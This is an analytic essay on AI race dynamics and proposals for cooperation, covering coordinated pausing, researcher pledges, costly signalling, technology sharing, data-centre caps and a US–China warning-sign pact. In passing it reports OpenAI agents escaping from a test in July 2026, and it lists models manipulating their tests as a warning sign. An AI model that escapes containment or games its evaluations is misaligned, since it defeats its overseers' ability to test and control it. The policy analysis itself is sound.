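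In 2018, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start helping any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did (quoted in Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019, *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*). OpenAI decides for itself whether a rival fits that description, so no rival can count on the promise.

*Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes that developers test their most advanced models for dangerous abilities, such as helping to make biological weapons, and pause if a model fails. The failed model's developer would stop training it and similar models, restrict access to similar models already in use, and publish no related research. Other developers would then do the same with their similar models. They would all resume once they had analysed the danger and put safeguards in place. Developers could do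 this voluntarily under public pressure, by agreement, through a shared auditor, or because the law required it.

The scheme reduces L because a developer that reports a danger doesn't fall behind while dealing with it. When OpenAI's agents escaped from a test in July 2026, OpenAI paused its own training. Under the scheme, its rivals would probably have had to pause work on similar models.

But the scheme also gives developers a reason to test less, or to deny that their models resemble the one that failed. Alaga and Schuett leave open how dangerous a result must be to trigger a pause and how similar a model must be for the pause to cover it. They also acknowledge that nobody could enforce the voluntary version. In a survey of 51 experts that they cite, 93% agreed that laboratories should pause after finding sufficiently dangerous abilities, but their answers did not commit any laboratory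 to pausing.

Individual researchers can make conditional promises as well. A researcher who refuses to work on a dangerous project loses their job, and the company hires somebody else. If several hundred agree to stop once enough colleagues have signed the same pledge, they will be much harder to replace.

Such pledges have a mixed record. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard asked colleagues to keep their work on nuclear chain reactions from Germany. Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris published its results anyway, and others soon did too. In 1974 leading biologists asked colleagues everywhere to postpone certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Researchers appear to have complied until participants at a conference the next year agreed on safety rules, though they gave up only a few months of work. The AI employees who signed the July 2026 statement did not promise to stop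 working. Researchers' pledges would also weaken as AI took over more of the research.

### Gestures a hostile rival would not make

The political scientist Andrew Kydd argued in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) that a gesture reassures a rival only if a hostile state would not have made it. A hostile state can give a speech about peace as easily as a peaceful state can. For a gesture to be convincing, a hostile state must stand to lose more by making it than it could gain by deceiving its rival.

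Suppose A and B each think there is a 60% chance that the other is friendly, with G = 1, and a 40% chance that it is hostile, with G = 3. As in the basic game, each side gets 10 if both relax, 8 if both stay vigilant, and 10 − L = 4 if it relaxes alone, with L = 6. A friendly side therefore needs to be 80% confident that the other will relax, so neither will relax completely. They could instead split the stakes into two halves. Each first chooses whether to relax on one half, then relaxes on the other only if both relaxed on the first. The table shows what each kind of side can expect to gain, compared with both staying vigilant throughout, if friendly rivals relax on the first half and hostile ones do not.

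| | Relaxes on the first half | Stays vigilant on the first half |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly side | −0.2 + 0.6 = 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Hostile side | −0.2 + 0.9 = 0.7 | 0.9 |

The −0.2 combines a 60% chance of gaining 1 (half of the rise from 8 to 10) with a 40% chance of losing 2 (half of the fall from 8 to 4). A friendly side accepts that risk because it can then relax safely on the other half. A hostile side does better by taking what it can immediately than by pretending to be friendly and exploiting its rival later. Relaxing on the first half therefore shows that a side is friendly, and two friendly sides can go on to relax completely.

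With these numbers, the first step has to put between 45% and about 55% of the stakes at risk. A hostile side would fake a smaller step to reach the larger prize, and a friendly side would not dare to take a larger one. This is a problem for Osgood's plan, because a step small enough to be safe may be too small to convince anyone.

Kydd's main example is Gorbachev, who announced in December 1988 that he would cut Soviet forces by half a million troops and withdraw six tank divisions from eastern Europe. A leader planning to attack western Europe would have wanted to keep those tanks.

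By this standard, OpenAI can learn little about Anthropic's motives from its six-week delay. Anthropic's shares rose on the day, so a company that cared only about winning might have done the same. Admitting evaluators is better evidence because a company with a secret project would risk exposure, while an honest one would lose some privacy. For a state, pausing a training run is a weak signal because it could restart the run within days. Letting foreign inspectors stay in its largest data centres would be a stronger signal because they would hinder a later attempt to race.

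Even a gesture that requires a sacrifice can fail. In the example, a friendly side that meets a hostile one loses 2 on the first half. A rival may also attribute the gesture to something else, such as weakness or a shortage of money.

### Sharing the technology

A laggard has little reason to accept an agreement that keeps it behind. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a bargain in which the leader shares some of its discoveries and the laggard gives up the most dangerous research. The idea comes from the Non-Proliferation Treaty's offer of civilian nuclear help. Only nine of the roughly 40 countries able to build nuclear weapons have done so, though alliances also helped limit the number.

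The leader could offer money instead of knowledge, but neither side could rely on the deal. If the leader paid in instalments, it could stop paying once it was too far ahead to catch. If it paid all at once, the laggard could take the money and keep racing. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race if the leader breaks its word, which gives the leader a continuing reason to comply. Neither side needs to monitor the other perfectly, because a leader could usually hide a discovery only by not selling products based on it.

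Stafford and Trager find that when winning is worth a lot, sharing works only if the gap between leader and laggard is neither too large nor too small. A leader that is far ahead has no need to share, and a laggard that is very close may prefer to try to win. Sharing can also backfire, and some critics say civilian nuclear aid helped spread weapons technology. Separating useful knowledge from dangerous knowledge would be even harder with general-purpose AI.

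The United States currently does the opposite, restricting chip exports and complaining about distillation. Chinese companies already learn from American models through distillation, so an American offer would have to include something they cannot get that way. Salib (2026) agrees in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept permanent second place, but wants the United States to threaten trade restrictions to get a deal. The threat might make racing less attractive to China, but it could also confirm Beijing's belief that it must become self-reliant.

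### Caps on data centres

A cap on new data centres would limit the race without requiring anyone to inspect the models. *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence*, a blog post written before the September 2026 summit, proposes that the United States and China each limit the gigawatts of data centres they add. Satellites can see sites that large, and inspectors could visit them and track their chips, as nuclear inspectors track uranium. Other countries could build more to serve their own people. The post predicts that the stock market would fall but argues that AI companies would benefit, because their customers are years away from using everything current models can do.

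The two countries would still have to agree on the size of each cap. Suppose the United States has 75 units of computing power and China has 15. If each may add 10 units, the American advantage falls from 5:1 to 3.4:1. If each may add a tenth of what it has, the ratio stays at 5:1 and the gap widens from 60 units to 66. The United States would prefer the proportional cap, and China would prefer the equal one.

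A cap on power also becomes less strict every year. At the rates of progress given earlier for chips and training methods, a gigawatt provides about 4.8 times as much effective training compute after one year. Countries could also shift some of their existing data centre capacity from serving customers to training. Scher and colleagues would avoid this by limiting the training itself, which is harder to check. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project called verified disclosure of how developers allocate their compute "a promising first step toward pacing the frontier".

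### The plan to delay superintelligence to 2040

The same group, the AI Futures Project, published a much more ambitious plan in July 2026, as a recommendation, not a prediction. In its scenario, the United States and China reach a deal in 2029 and delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to *Executive summary*, an outline of the plan by the blogger hardlyworking1, it would begin with each country declaring its compute and the world pausing all new training runs during the negotiations.

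Training would resume under "total research transparency", with companies publishing their algorithms and training code. Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, who wrote the plan with five others, would have them disclose "everything but the model weights". This would reduce G because competitors could quickly copy any discovery. Companies would also have less reason to pay for safety research, so governments would subsidise it.

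The plan also includes "mutually assured compute destruction". The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, next to China, and China would build its own in Canada, next to the United States. If the deal collapsed, each country would destroy its data centres before the other could seize them. Both would then fall back on smaller reserves of chips, in proportions they had agreed in advance.

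*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by a member of the Plan A team, estimates a roughly 50% chance that an international slowdown would collapse or seriously deteriorate within ten years, and a roughly 20% chance that a secret project would overtake the deal. If these risks were independent, the deal would have a 40% chance of avoiding both. A collapse could leave the world worse off than no deal, because both countries would have more compute to race with. The post estimates a 95% chance of a great future if governments carry out the plan well, compared with 20% if they do not slow down at all. These are personal guesses, and the 95% assumes good execution, which is much of the difficulty.

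Openness would also help cheats. The post estimates that secret projects could use 38% of all progress under total transparency and 7% under the strictest secrecy. But the strictest secrecy would give outsiders almost no information to help them judge whether the models were safe.

In *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critic of the AI Futures Project's plan objects that it has no procedure for settling disputes. In the scenario, the two presidents argue over a new training method until one gives way. A country could also trigger the destruction for reasons unrelated to AI safety, for example because its economy depended less on chips. One of the plan's authors replied that even an unstructured deal would be better than the present race, and invited critics to suggest a better procedure. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, warns that putting data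 centres within easy reach of a rival could lead to seizure or a hasty attack after a false alarm. That would increase L, which the arrangement should reduce.

### A pact that does not rest on trust

Shlomit Wagman, a former chair of the risk group at the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets international rules against money laundering, makes a more modest proposal in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026). The two countries would negotiate when to slow AI development rather than how fast to pursue it. They would agree in advance on warning signs, such as AI doing much more AI research by itself, models trying to manipulate their tests, or an unusual jump in computing. When the signs appeared, both would slow or pause particular kinds of work. The only value they would need to share is a wish to avoid catastrophe.

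Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible and wants cheating to be "sufficiently detectable, and sufficiently costly" that complying is the better choice. Deterrence works the same way in the inspection game. Wagman's earlier article, *The Pope and Anthropic agree* (2026), models the penalties on FATF. Independent experts would review companies and states, and those that failed would lose market access and cooperation. The United States and China would have to agree, but a wider group such as the G20 would apply much of the pressure.

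FATF puts countries that fail its reviews on a grey list or a black list, and banks elsewhere become wary of them. No group of countries could treat the United States or China that way without doing itself great harm. The Responsible AI Institute's *The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is a model for the G7* notes that critics find the system slow to respond to new kinds of financial crime, and AI changes much faster.

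The two governments could also disagree about whether a warning sign had appeared. The acceleration that METR found at Anthropic looks like one of Wagman's signs, but someone would have to decide how much acceleration counts. METR also had access to Anthropic's internal data, and neither government is likely to offer the other similar access.

### Five conditions for cooperation

Askell and colleagues, who all worked with OpenAI at the time, identify five conditions that make it easier for AI developers to cooperate on safety. Each corresponds to part of the basic game. The scores are rough judgements of the position in late 2026 and also cover the two governments.

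| Condition | In the basic game | American developers | United States and China |
|---|---|---|---|
| High Trust | Each side thinks the other is likely to relax | Fair | Poor |
| Shared Upside | Both gain a lot by relaxing together | Fair | Fair |
| Low Exposure | L is small | Good for a few weeks, poor for longer | Fair for the leader, poor for the follower |
| Low Advantage | G is small | Poor | Poor |
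| Shared Downside | Both do badly if both stay vigilant | Good | Fair |

American developers have begun to admit the same kind of evaluators, but they still have to guess at each other's unreleased models. Trust between the American and Chinese governments is much lower. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock* (2026) concluded in March that geopolitical rivals cannot trust mutual limits on military capabilities, and Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) found the two countries moving further apart. Thorbecke's *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (2026) reports that a social media account linked to Chinese state television warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China. EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026) reports that the United States and eight partners agreed in November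 to protect AI supply networks from risks involving China.

Developers could save a lot of money by relaxing their vigilance together, but the threat of lawsuits reduces the benefit. The American and Chinese governments would save too, though China would gain less from a deal that kept it second. Anthropic has shown that a company can delay for a few weeks without obvious harm, but a delay of several months would use up a typical American developer's whole lead.

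Low Advantage is the condition furthest from being met. Askell and colleagues point out that close competition makes cooperation harder, because a small increase in speed can put a company in the lead. G will also grow if AI speeds up AI research, since a company that gets ahead could then extend its lead.

Shared Downside is the most favourable, because the heads of the leading companies say publicly that an uncontrolled race could end in catastrophe. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* finds the same fear in both countries and recommends starting with narrow, practical measures. Trump sounds much less worried in public, so the governments score lower.

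The five conditions also affect each other. A company that expects a rival to be punished for cheating has more reason to trust it. Askell and colleagues compare self-regulation in the American nuclear power and chemical industries. The nuclear industry's scheme has a better reputation, possibly because a government regulator backs it and can impose penalties. Some AI developers admit evaluators, but no such regulator backs this arrangement yet, and no law requires the developers to slow down because of what the evaluators find.
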